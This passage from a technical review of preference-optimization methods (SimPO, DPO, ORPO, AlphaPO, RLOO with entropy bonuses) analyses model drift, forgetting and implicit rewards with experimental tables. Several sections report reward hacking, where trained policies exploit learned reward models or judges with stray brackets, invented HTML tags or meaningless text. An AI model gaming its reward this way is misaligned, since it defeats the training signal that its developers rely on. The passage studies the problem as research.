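Meng and colleagues attribute the small divergence to a small learning rate, varied data and robust models. The learning rates were indeed small, ranging from 3 × 10^−7 to 1 × 10^−6, compared with 2 × 10^−5 in the SFT stage, and training lasted one epoch. After users complained that the released Llama 3 model had lost other skills, Meng and colleagues varied the learning rate, and later did the same with Gemma 2. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and zero-shot scores on GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects).

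| Model | Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| | 4 × 10^−7 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| | 5 × 10^−7 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| | 1 × 10^−6 | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | before SimPO | 51.1 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
| | 6 × 10^−7 | 71.7 | 88.3 | 72.2 |
| | 8 × 10^−7 | 72.4 | 88.0 | 72.2 |
| | 1 × 10^−6 | 71.0 | 87.4 | 71.5 |

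For Llama 3, doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10^−7 raised the win rate by 9 points but lowered the math score by almost 20 points. Gemma 2 lost almost nothing at the same rate. Robustness to the learning rate therefore depends on the model and cannot be assumed. These runs do not test the effect of data variety.

A low learning rate limits how far a model drifts in a given number of steps, but it does not pull the model back toward its starting point. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), raising the learning rate from 10^−6 to 10^−5 during SFT of a Mistral model made the KL divergence climb faster and significantly reduced general capabilities, as scored by a reward model. According to the paper, the lower rate would reach the same divergence with more steps. SimPO's small learning rate and single epoch thus limit drift much as early stopping does.

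Meng and colleagues warn that SimPO training could in principle reach a low loss while the model's output degenerates. They saw no such collapse "with proper tuning". That qualification matters because tuning involves keeping the runs that score well and discarding the others.

In *AlphaPO*, Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025) also measured SimPO's divergence, this time on Mistral-Instruct and Llama-3-Instruct. The models stayed close to where they started. The divergence rose during training and then levelled off, but the win rate did not always rise with it, so the last checkpoint was not necessarily the best.

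### Methods with a reference model drift too

This pattern can also occur when the loss includes a reference model. In 2024, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC with a reference model, each at seven values of β. As the KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell. Researchers already knew of this overoptimization from RLHF, where the policy exploits errors in a separate reward model.

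The decline also began early. With small values of β, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually did best after only a quarter of an epoch, then got worse as the divergence grew. The 1-billion-parameter models drifted further and deteriorated almost at once. IPO drifted less than the other two methods. Adding a length penalty changed the curve but did not remove the decline, so longer summaries did not fully explain it.

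The researchers fitted the win rates with a formula from earlier work on RLHF:

R(d) = d(a − b log d), with d = √KL(π‖π_ref)

Here a and b are fitted constants, and the curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d fit about as well, so the data support the rise and fall more than they support this particular formula.

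In a more recent comparison that includes the reference-free losses, Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B against its KL divergence from a reference model across many settings of β and the learning rate. Losses that compare the two responses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO's odds-ratio term) reached higher win rates than losses that treat each response separately, although the confidence intervals overlapped. Both groups contain losses with and without a reference model, so having a reference model does not explain the difference.

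The reference model did affect where the curves began. At high β, the odds-ratio losses did not start near zero divergence, because they contain no constraint toward the starting model. This fits the SimPO arithmetic above, in which a high β still leaves wrong rankings to correct. Gorbatovski and colleagues add that β still limits the size of updates by scaling the gradient. Their curves show the best trade-offs found in a large search, so a single untuned run could end much further from the starting model for the same win rate.

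### Effects of the target margin

Varying the target margin γ shows more directly how the loss changes the likelihoods. In the SimPO ablation, setting γ to zero lowered the length-controlled win rate by 4.7 points on Mistral-Base but only 1.2 on Mistral-Instruct, where the tuned margin was just 0.3.

Meng and colleagues also tried a range of margins γ on Mistral-Base. A larger γ raised the reward accuracy, spread the rewards out, and lowered the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses. Reward accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward. As γ grew, the win rate rose and then fell, and a large enough margin could make the model degenerate. Ranking the pairs more accurately did not guarantee better answers, perhaps because a margin also distorts the calibration of the likelihoods. Hong and colleagues had also warned, when they designed ORPO,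 that suppressing rejected responses too strongly may lead to degeneration.

The gradient explains part of the decline. As γ grows, the weights of all pairs approach 1, so training no longer concentrates on the pairs the model ranks wrongly. It keeps lowering the likelihood of rejected responses at nearly full strength, even in pairs the model has long ranked correctly.

Gupta, Tang and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they varied the margin γ in AlphaPO, their modification of SimPO. They also found that a larger margin produced longer responses, which they attribute to a large γ dominating the length-normalized reward gap in the loss. This explanation is incomplete, because the gradient of each log-probability is divided by the response's length whatever the value of γ.

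In Meng and colleagues' experiments, adding a constant margin to DPO barely changed its length-controlled win rate on Mistral-Base (15.1 to 15.2) and lowered it on Mistral-Instruct (26.8 to 23.0). The constant margin probably didn't help because DPO's reference model already supplies a margin for each pair.

### How the gap can grow while both likelihoods fall

SimPO's loss can fall even when the chosen responses become less likely. If their average log-probability falls from −0.6 to −0.9 while that of the rejected responses falls from −0.8 to −1.6, the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.7 and the loss goes down. *AlphaPO* calls this likelihood displacement, a term it takes from Razin and colleagues.

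It happens because both responses depend on the same parameters. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two average log-probabilities, and let s collect the learning rate, β and the pair's weight. A small step of gradient descent moves the parameters by s(g_w − g_l). To a first approximation, the average log-probabilities then change as follows:

chosen: s(‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l)

rejected: s(g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

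The gap changes by the difference between these, s‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative. But the chosen response still becomes less probable when g_w·g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖². For example, if ‖g_w‖² = 1, ‖g_l‖² = 4, g_w·g_l = 1.5 and s = 0.1, the chosen response's average log-probability falls by 0.05, the rejected response's falls by 0.25, and the gap grows by 0.2.

Two responses to one prompt often share a topic, a format and many phrases, which tends to make g_w·g_l large. Improbable text also tends to have larger gradients, so as training makes rejected responses less probable, reducing their probability further becomes more likely to reduce that of the chosen responses too. Even ORPO's SFT term did not prevent this on Mistral 7B at λ = 1.0.

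The fall is harmless if the lost probability goes to other good answers, such as paraphrases of the chosen response, but the model gets worse if it goes to bad ones. A loss that depends only on the gap is the same either way. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues give an extreme example with three possible responses and two judges who disagree about the first two. DPO's loss is at its minimum when the first two responses each have a probability of 0.5, but also when nearly all the probability goes to the third, which neither judge has seen.

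They also trained a small recurrent network on a toy task with a single preference between two sequences. Even after SFT on the preferred sequence, DPO, IPO and SLiC made both sequences less probable and moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. The effect is therefore not peculiar to large language models, but the toy task doesn't measure how often it harms them.

For the Pythia models, the same researchers compared the summaries' win rates with the drop in the chosen responses' log-probability relative to the reference model. As the log-probability fell, the win rate first rose and then declined. A method that prevented the drop entirely might therefore also prevent the initial improvement.

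### What AlphaPO changes

AlphaPO changes the shape of SimPO's reward. With P(y|x) again the geometric mean of the token probabilities, the reward is

r_α(x, y) = β(1 − P(y|x)^(−α))/α

As α approaches 0, this reward becomes SimPO's, β log P. At α = −1 it is β(P − 1), which is linear in P, and at α = 1 it is β(1 − 1/P). The reward's derivative with respect to log P is βP^(−α), so the two responses in a pair no longer have equal weights. A positive α gives more weight to the less probable response, and a negative α favors the more probable one.

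In terms of the gradients above, the chosen response's likelihood does not fall as long as

(P_l/P_w)^α ≥ g_w·g_l/‖g_w‖²

In the earlier example, the right-hand side is 1.5. If the average log-probabilities are −0.6 and −0.8, the condition requires α to be about −2 or lower. If the model ranks the same pair in the wrong order, α must be about 2 or higher, so no single value protects the chosen response in both kinds of pair.

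Values of α far from zero reduce the movement in another way. Gupta, Tang and colleagues proved that the gradient of a correctly ranked pair vanishes as α goes to plus or minus infinity, so training stops widening gaps that are already positive. For a wrongly ranked pair, the gradient vanishes as α goes to minus infinity but normally grows without limit as α goes to plus infinity, so a large positive α concentrates training on these pairs.

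Even a small positive α has some of this effect. Suppose the average log-probabilities are −0.9 for the chosen response and −1.6 for the rejected one, with β = 2.5 and γ = 0. SimPO then gives both responses a weight of 0.15 (the weights here omit the factor β). With α = 0.25, the reward gap is 37 percent wider, and the weights drop to 0.10 for the chosen response and 0.12 for the rejected one.

In experiments on Mistral-Instruct and Gemma 2 with α between −2 and 2, the likelihoods changed most when α was near zero and least at the extremes. The best AlpacaEval 2 scores came at slightly positive values. With PairRM used to choose the training pairs, Llama-3-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 45.4, compared with 42.1 for SimPO and 39.2 for DPO. With ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, the lead over SimPO was 1.4 points on Llama 3 and 0.4 on Gemma 2. On Arena-Hard, the Gemma 2 model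 scored 57.7, below DPO's 60.7.

The paper attributes the gains to milder displacement, but its results make this uncertain. Displacement was smallest at α = 2 and −2, where scores were lower, and the best values of α were close to zero, which SimPO uses. Changing α also changes the scale of the reward gap, much as changing β does, and tuning an extra hyperparameter gives more chances of finding a good run. The results do show that the shape of the reward affects how far the likelihoods move.

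### The diversity of ORPO's answers

Hong and colleagues measured how varied a model's answers are, which neither the KL divergence nor the likelihood of fixed responses measures. They sampled five responses to each of 160 AlpacaEval prompts at a temperature of 1. They then embedded the responses with Gemini-Pro and computed the average cosine similarity between the vectors. A higher similarity means less diversity.

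| Model | Same prompt | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, SFT and DPO | 0.801 | 0.602 |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 0.891 | 0.517 |
| Llama-2, SFT and DPO | 0.889 | 0.566 |
| Llama-2, ORPO | 0.901 | 0.509 |

ORPO's answers to the same prompt were more alike than DPO's, while its answers to different prompts were less alike. Hong and colleagues infer that ORPO concentrates probability on the desired tokens and makes responses more specific to the instruction. This is consistent with ORPO's SFT term, which rewards high probability on particular responses.

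The DPO models make a poor baseline, though. Elsewhere in the paper, the Llama-2 model trained with SFT and DPO produced output that could not be scored on AlpacaEval, and the Phi-2 equivalent had a win rate of 0.8 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 6.4 percent for ORPO. Incoherent answers can differ without being usefully diverse. The table also omits the starting models, so it does not show how much diversity either method removed.

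### Mathematics and other skills

The most practical way to measure drift is to test skills the model had before offline training, and the largest losses are in math. Meng and colleagues tested all their models on GSM8K with five worked examples in the prompt. They started ORPO from the same SFT models as the other methods because this gave better results than starting from the pretrained models.

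| Method | SFT term | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | no | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
| SimPO | no | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 |
| RRHF | yes | 4.8 | 37.8 | 44.3 | 66.1 |
| SLiC-HF | yes | 33.7 | 39.7 | 48.8 | 66.6 |
| CPO | yes | 33.1 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 67.4 |
| ORPO | yes | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 |

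Math scores fell in all four settings after training with SimPO, but they also fell with DPO, and the two methods scored about the same on Mistral-Base and Llama-3-Instruct. Including a reference model in the loss did not reliably prevent the decline.

Meng and colleagues suggest that ORPO's SFT term protected its GSM8K score, but the evidence is mixed. The Mistral-Base results seem to support this strongly, since ORPO gained 14 points while DPO and SimPO each lost about 6. On Mistral-Instruct, however, ORPO fell by 3.6 points and DPO by only 0.2. With 1,319 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so ORPO's drop there is modest, but it is not a gain. RRHF also has an SFT term, yet its score on Mistral-Base fell to 4.8. KTO, which has a reference model and no SFT term, raised the same model's score to 38.5.

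ORPO improved in both Base settings and declined in both Instruct settings, possibly because the chosen responses came from different sources. In the Base settings, other models wrote them, and imitating them could teach a weaker model some mathematics. In the Instruct settings, the starting model wrote them itself, so it had less to learn from them.

A more controlled test added an SFT term to SimPO itself, using Llama-3-Instruct and preference pairs chosen by ArmoRM. SimPO alone had lowered the GSM8K math score from 68.7 to 55.7, and adding the SFT term raised it to 64.1. But the term also reduced chat performance, lowering the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 53.7 to 41.4.

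Meng and colleagues also mention falling likelihoods as a possible explanation. In math, changing one token can make a right answer wrong, as in 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 5. Training on such pairs can widen the gap between the two answers' likelihoods without making the correct one more probable. Their other possible causes are the training data, the hyperparameters and a mismatch in how the tests format the prompts.

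Prompt format clearly matters for some skills. The Llama 3 SimPO model with a win rate of 53.7 scored 66.5 on MMLU with five examples in the prompt, barely below the starting model's 67.1. Without examples, the score fell from 61.7 to 54.9. The model evidently kept most of the knowledge but became worse at using it without examples. On GSM8K the score dropped sharply in both formats, so the loss in math is harder to attribute to prompt format.

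*Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar failure. DPO, KTO and R-DPO lowered scores on commonsense questions, partly because the models gave the content of an answer instead of picking an option, or said they didn't know. In Meng and colleagues' tests, by contrast, preference training generally improved commonsense reasoning. It also raised most scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, although a few methods, including DPO and ORPO, scored slightly below the starting model on Mistral-Instruct. The direction of drift evidently depends on the skill, the test and the training data.

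### Newer measurements of forgetting

Research on other training methods links forgetting to KL divergence. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared SFT with online reinforcement learning and found that a model's divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, predicted how much it forgot of its earlier skills. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an R² of 0.96 for this relationship. At a given divergence, models trained with either method forgot the same amount.

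If this carries over to SimPO, measuring the divergence on the training prompts would give early warning of losses like those on GSM8K. The published measurements don't test whether it does. Meng and colleagues tracked the divergence on Mistral-Base but varied the learning rate on Llama 3 and Gemma 2. *AlphaPO* reports divergence on Llama 3 but has no math scores.

*CapTrack* (2026) held training duration and optimization effort constant and found that DPO consistently caused much less forgetting than instruction fine-tuning. The paper suggests that preference data leave more of the original model intact because they specify only which response is better. This is a reason to doubt that an SFT term always protects a model from forgetting. With a small λ, ORPO is mostly SFT, so it might cause more forgetting than DPO when the chosen responses are unlike the model's own.

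The composition of the data may matter as much as the loss. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) updated models' factual knowledge through continued pretraining followed by preference training, and measured the average score on the six benchmarks Meng and colleagues used. The average fell by 0.071 in total, but only 0.008 of that came from the preference stage, and the other preference losses in the comparison had similarly small effects. Half of the training data consisted of general preference pairs, which the paper credits with part of the stability. This is consistent with Meng and colleagues' view that varied data limit forgetting, but the paper did not measure the effect of the general pairs separately.

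## Online reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty

Apart from its margin and length normalization, SimPO's loss is the offline form of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. SimPO trains on a fixed set of responses, while in the online form the policy generates new responses throughout training and a separate reward model scores them. Çağatan and Akgün tested the online form by replacing the KL penalty in RLHF with an entropy bonus, and many of their runs failed.

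### The experiment

The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. For each post, the policy writes several summaries of at most 53 tokens, and the reward model scores them. The RLOO algorithm (REINFORCE leave-one-out) then makes a summary more probable if it scored above the average of the others for the same post, and less probable if below. GPT-4o-mini judged the trained models' summaries against the dataset's reference summaries.

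With r_φ as the reward model's score, the two versions maximize

KL penalty: r_φ(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

entropy bonus: r_φ(x, y) − (β/|y|) log π(y|x)

Without the division by |y|, the policy could increase its entropy bonus by writing longer responses. SimPO's normalized reward also nearly follows from the objective in the second line, so this test is closer to SimPO than a test with a plain entropy bonus would be.

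The two versions differ in strength because only the entropy term is divided by length, although Çağatan and Akgün say that they differ only in whether the added term refers to an external model. The KL runs used β = 0.05, which subtracts 0.05 from the reward for each unit of the log ratio. The entropy runs used six values of β from 0.01 to 0.5. For a 40-token summary, these add between 0.00025 and 0.0125 to the reward for each unit of −log π. The largest is a quarter of the KL coefficient, and the smallest is close to no regularization.

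### Results by model size and learning rate

With the KL penalty, training was stable for all three models at a learning rate of 10^−6. The entropy runs did much worse:

| Model | 10^−6 | 10^−7 | 5 × 10^−8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | overoptimized | stable, better than SFT | |
| 2.8B | overoptimized | overoptimized | overoptimized |
| 6.9B | overoptimized | stable | |

At a learning rate of 10^−6, every run with the entropy bonus overoptimized quickly, whatever the coefficient. At 10^−7, the 1B model improved on its SFT starting point, but it did about as well with the entropy coefficient set to zero, so its stability came from the low learning rate rather than the bonus.

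The 2.8B model failed at all six coefficients with both low learning rates, and never beat its SFT starting point. Oddly, this middle size did worst. With one random seed per configuration, chance could explain some of this, although bad luck in individual runs is unlikely to explain all twelve failures. However, the runs presumably shared a starting model and a reward model. If that reward model was unusually easy to exploit, it could have spoiled all of them, while in the runs with a KL penalty, the penalty kept the policy away from the reward model's errors.

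The KL divergence from the SFT model also grew differently. In well-tuned runs with the KL penalty, it rose at first and then grew slowly. In runs with the entropy bonus, it grew roughly linearly for the 1B and 6.9B models without an immediate collapse, but similar values coincided with severe overoptimization in the 2.8B model. A divergence that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another, and the entropy bonus does nothing to keep the policy within the safe range.

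### The two controls

Overoptimization might result from optimizer steps that are too large, but stricter clipping did not prevent it in the 2.8B model. Training used the clipping rule from PPO, which ignores further gains from changing a token's probability once the change within an update exceeds a set fraction, normally 20 percent. Çağatan and Akgün lowered this fraction to 0.01 percent for the 2.8B model, and the KL divergence between successive versions of the policy still increased.

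This rules out loose clipping as the cause, but even tight clipping doesn't firmly limit how far the model can move from its starting point. Clipping takes effect only after a probability has left the permitted range, so the first step on each new batch goes through in full, and small steps in the same direction add up. A KL penalty, by contrast, measures the total distance from the starting model.

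The other control reversed the sign of the entropy term, so that it penalized randomness instead of rewarding it. For the 1B model at 10^−6, where the bonus had failed, training was stable with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1. At 0.05, the win rate was competitive with the KL penalty's. A coefficient of 0.01 was too weak, and values of 0.2 or more stalled learning.

Reversing the sign did not fix the 2.8B model's training. The reward stopped improving with coefficients below 0.05, and the model eventually overoptimized with coefficients of 0.1 and above. Çağatan and Akgün think the reward stopped improving because small coefficients constrain the policy. That is hard to believe, since a coefficient of 0.01 barely changes the reward and was too weak to restrain the 1B model.

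They conclude from the 1B result that the entropy term itself contributes to the instability. But the result shows only that an entropy penalty helps, not that a bonus hurts. Training with neither might also fail at a learning rate of 10^−6. To tell whether the bonus hurts, we need to compare training with and without it at the same learning rate. The 1B model did equally well in both cases at 10^−7.

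### The missing restoring force

Çağatan and Akgün attribute the failures to the entropy term's inability to keep the policy close to the reference model. The KL term grows as the policy drifts from the reference, which pulls the policy back, whereas the entropy term gives a response a larger bonus as its probability shrinks.

Suppose the policy and the reference model both give an ordinary 40-token summary an average log-probability of −1 per token. The KL penalty is then 0, and the entropy bonus at β = 0.5 is 0.5. Now suppose the policy starts writing garbled text that averages −3 per token under the policy and −8 under the reference model. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the penalty rises to 0.05 × 40 × 5 = 10, while the entropy bonus rises to 1.5. Training rescaled the reward model's scores to a standard deviation of about 1, so a penalty of 10 is large enough to deter the policy from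 writing such text, whereas the extra bonus of 1 gives it a real incentive to do so.

At β = 0.01, however, the extra bonus for the garbled text is only 0.02, so the runs with small coefficients must have failed mainly because nothing stopped the policy from exploiting the reward model, rather than because the bonus rewarded doing so.

The optimal policy supports the same conclusion. As with SimPO's optimum, nonsense is more likely than a good summary unless the reward for nonsense is lower by more than β log V. For Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this threshold is 5.4 at β = 0.5 and 0.11 at β = 0.01. A larger coefficient would therefore have made the optimum worse, and a smaller one relies entirely on the reward model to rule out nonsense.

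An entropy bonus pulls the policy toward the uniform distribution. It would discourage exploiting the reward model by repeating one phrase, because that lowers entropy. The overoptimized Pythia models evidently drifted toward higher entropy instead, since the entropy bonus rose during training in those runs but declined in stable ones.

Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge that this pattern is a correlation. The bonus could have caused the drift, or a policy that was already degenerating could have chosen less probable tokens and earned a larger bonus as a result. The divergence between successive policies is better evidence. It kept growing in the entropy runs, despite much lower learning rates, but stayed bounded in the KL runs, even in those that eventually overoptimized because the KL coefficient was too small.

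These results all come from one summarization task and one family of fairly old models. Çağatan and Akgün also tried Anthropic's dialogue data but dropped it because they could not get DPO to beat SFT reliably on it.

### Why SimPO can still work offline

Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed data and the target margin in offline training take over the reference model's role. Their evidence for the margin is the steady batch averages from their DPO run, which reveal little about individual pairs.

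Their SimPO runs suggest that the margin does not stabilize training. They trained Pythia 1B on TL;DR with several margins. At a learning rate of 10^−6, which works well for DPO, SimPO overoptimized at every margin from 0 to 2, and the likelihoods of the responses fell to extreme values. Larger margins made the overoptimization worse, which is not surprising, because a larger margin pushes the policy to separate the responses further. SimPO did much better at a learning rate of 2 × 10^−7. They also point out that SimPO can match DPO without a margin.

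The fixed data are a more plausible explanation. In offline training, a preference pair loses influence as the model learns it, but RLOO doesn't reduce a sample's influence in this way. If four summaries of a post score 1, 1, 1 and 3, the last one beats the average of the others by 2, and RLOO gives its update that same weight early or late in the run. If that summary scored well by exploiting an error in the reward model, the policy will produce more summaries like it and then train on them.

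In offline training, the loss does not detect when probability moves to text outside the dataset. In online training, the policy will sample that text and a good reward model will give it a low reward. Fixed data therefore protect the policy mainly when training is short and its steps are small.

Çağatan and Akgün deny that a low learning rate is the whole explanation, because one of SimPO's Llama 3 configurations used a higher rate than DPO. But in the SimPO paper's own tests, the higher rate, 10^−6, lowered Llama 3's math score by about 20 points.

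Their experiments also show a smaller difference between offline and online training than they claim. For the 1B model, DPO (offline) and the KL penalty (online) both work at a learning rate of 10^−6, while SimPO (offline) and the entropy bonus (online) both need a lower rate. Only the 2.8B model failed online at every rate, and they report SimPO runs only for the 1B model. The rest of the contrast comes from comparing Pythia summarizers with the larger chat models in the SimPO paper, which differ in data, task and ability. Running SimPO on Pythia 2.8B would test the claim and take little compute.

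### Entropy bonuses in other experiments

Other researchers have also had little success with entropy bonuses in language models, though their failures have rarely been this complete. In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used PPO without a KL penalty to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Adding an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.001 lowered the score in four of six cases, including both cases with a learned reward model. The changes were small, less than one percentage point on the math and number-puzzle tasks.

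Output length mattered more. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, a mild bonus helped the 1.5B model when output was limited to 32 tokens. With a limit of 512 tokens, even the mildest bonus no longer helped, and a coefficient of 0.01 cut accuracy from 64.1 percent to practically zero. On the MATH competition problems, every coefficient hurt performance once the limit reached 4,096 tokens.

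Huang and colleagues attribute this to a risk that accumulates with each token. An entropy bonus moves a little probability from sensible tokens to the huge number of senseless ones. If the chance of a senseless token is ε at each step, a response of T tokens avoids them all with probability (1 − ε)^T. For ε = 0.001, this probability is 95 percent for 53 tokens, 36 percent for 1,024 and 0.03 percent for 8,192. The Pythia summaries are short, so this risk probably matters less for them, and errors in the reward model remain the more likely cause there.

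Huang and colleagues' remedy is to give the bonus only for randomness among the most probable tokens, such as the smallest set that covers 99 percent of the probability. This beat PPO without a bonus in all six cases. On the preference task, the 1.5B model's average reward rose from 3.24 to 3.88. But the same reward model provided both the training signal and the test score, and they did not study reward hacking, so the gain may not reflect better answers.

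Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, reaches a similar diagnosis mathematically. Maximizing reward plus λ times the entropy can leave the policy short of the best reward by up to

λ (H log V − log N)

where H is the response length, V the vocabulary size and N the number of optimal responses. The bracket is the difference in entropy between a policy that picks tokens at random and the most varied policy that is still optimal. For 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, the first term is about 11,900λ. At λ = 0.0001 this already exceeds a reward of 1 for a right answer, and having a million optimal responses would reduce it by only 14λ.

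This is an upper bound, so the loss can be large but isn't necessarily. Shen also ran a small simulation with 100,000 possible actions. The entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when five or fewer were.

The usable range of coefficients can also be narrow. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a coefficient of 0.005 made the entropy of a 7B math model explode, while 0.001 did not. Still, the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports strong results both with and without entropy bonuses, so a small bonus is not always harmful.

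### Dropping the KL penalty when answers are checkable

Many recent reasoning models have been trained successfully without the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system for math, omits it because a model has to move far from where it started to learn to write long chains of reasoning. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Open-Reasoner-Zero, Dr. GRPO, MiMo and Skywork-OR1 leave it out too. In Skywork-OR1's ablation, the penalty held the policy so close to the reference model that its score on a math competition stopped improving. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls removing the penalty common practice and reports neither overoptimization nor unstable training as a result.

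These projects don't show that maximum-entropy RL works, because dropping a KL penalty is not the same as adding an entropy bonus. They all use a reward that a program can check, such as whether the final answer matches the known one. A learned reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy drifts from the starting model, but a rule that compares answers works equally well on text unlike anything the starting model would write, and it gives nonsense no credit for correctness.

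Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, come close to isolating this effect. They trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K twice, once with a rule checking the answers and once with a 1.5B language model judging them. The table shows test accuracy in percent:

| Model | Reward | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
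|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | rule | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| 0.5B | judge | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| 1.5B | rule | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| 1.5B | judge | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the rule, the KL penalty did not help the larger model and lowered the smaller one's score by 8 points. With the judge, the 1.5B model, which solved 37.5 percent of the problems before training, lost its ability to solve them when trained without regularization. Unregularized policies learned to exploit the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. The 1.5B results come from single runs, and nobody tuned the KL coefficient for these tasks, but neither could explain a gap of more than 50 points.

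The last column is a reason not to blame every failure on the missing reference model. Gradient regularization, which uses no reference model, penalizes the size of the policy's gradient. This steers training toward solutions where small changes to the parameters barely affect the reward. On AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following task with a learned reward model, a 3B model trained this way had a win rate of 59.2 percent, compared with 52.8 percent with a KL penalty and 44.2 percent with no regularization. Online training with a learned reward can therefore work without a reference model, as long as something other than an entropy bonus restrains it.

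The reference also doesn't have to be the starting model. On TL;DR, Ackermann and colleagues periodically reset the reference to the current policy, and Pythia 1B's win rate rose from 62.2 to 78.1 percent. In theory, training to the optimum after each of i resets should give the same result as dividing β by i from the start. In practice, lowering β did not match the resets, so here too the path of training mattered more than the objective's optimum.

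Training with checkable rewards sometimes still needs regularization. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training easily collapsed without a KL penalty, and that a coefficient as small as 0.0001 prevented this. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model to reason, kept the penalty for stability.

A reward can also be only partly checkable. In the GSM8K experiments, correct formatting earned up to 3 points and a correct answer earned 2, and without regularization the 0.5B policy focused too much on formatting. When the checker is itself a trained model, the policy can exploit its errors. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a policy learned to fool a trained verifier by writing a single bracket or long stretches of meaningless text, and training eventually collapsed.

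A KL penalty does not fully solve the problem of a faulty verifier either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that the penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a strong penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent in one experiment with an imperfect verifier. The penalty kept the proportion of accepted answers that were right at the starting model's level, whereas training without it would have raised that proportion.

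## Tests of the implicit reward as a scorer of responses

Most RLHF experiments use a separate network as the reward model. A policy trained on preferences can also score any response, using its implicit reward. Researchers can use these scores to pick the best of several candidate answers, filter training data or label new preference pairs. DPO's and SimPO's scores measure different things, which affects their uses.

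### Anchored and unanchored rewards

DPO's reward starts at zero for every response, so any later score measures what preference training changed. Before the first training step, SimPO's reward already equals β times the starting model's average log-probability, so common phrasing scores high from the start.

Suppose a user asks why their bread won't rise. One answer is vague ("There are many possible reasons, and it depends on your recipe") and the other is specific ("Your yeast may be dead, so test it in warm water"). Let each have 20 tokens, with β = 0.1 for DPO's reward and β = 2 for SimPO's:

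| | Vague answer | Specific answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability before training | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| Average log-probability after training | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| DPO reward before training | 0 | 0 |
| DPO reward after training | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| SimPO reward before training | −1.0 | −2.8 |
| SimPO reward after training | −1.2 | −2.2 |

Training made the specific answer more likely and the vague one less likely, so DPO's reward is 0.8 higher for the specific answer. SimPO's reward is still 1.0 higher for the vague answer, because training closed only 0.8 of the initial gap of 1.8.

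SimPO's reward combines how likely the starting model found a response with how much training changed that likelihood. If the starting model found the preferred response less likely than the rejected one, further training on that pair would keep raising the preferred response, but on a new pair the model has to make up the difference by generalizing from its training.

Anyone who has kept the starting model can subtract its contribution to the reward, but the result is not a clean measure of preference. Suppose two training pairs both end with a SimPO reward gap of 1, after starting at −0.6 and 0.6. Subtracting the starting gaps leaves 1.6 and 0.4. The first result is four times the second only because the starting model ranked the first pair wrongly, so these results don't measure how strongly the judges felt.

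### How often the two rankings disagree

Meng and colleagues trained a DPO model on UltraFeedback pairs, then compared how DPO's reward and the average log-likelihood ranked those pairs. Among the pairs that the reward ranked correctly, the average log-likelihood ranked almost half the other way, about what one would expect if the two rankings were unrelated. Poor generalization can't be the reason, since the model was trained on these pairs.

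The size of the mismatch depends on β. Liu, Liu and Cohan measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, on UltraFeedback's validation set. They scored each response once by DPO's reward and once by the policy's probability π(y|x), without dividing by length. The table gives percentages:

| β | Mistral 7B, reward | Mistral 7B, policy | Tulu 2 7B, reward | Tulu 2 7B, policy |
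|---|---|---|---|---|
| before DPO | 50.0 | 43.5 | 50.0 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 71.8 | 49.5 | 77.3 | 46.2 |
| 0.05 | 74.4 | 51.3 | 77.8 | 48.3 |
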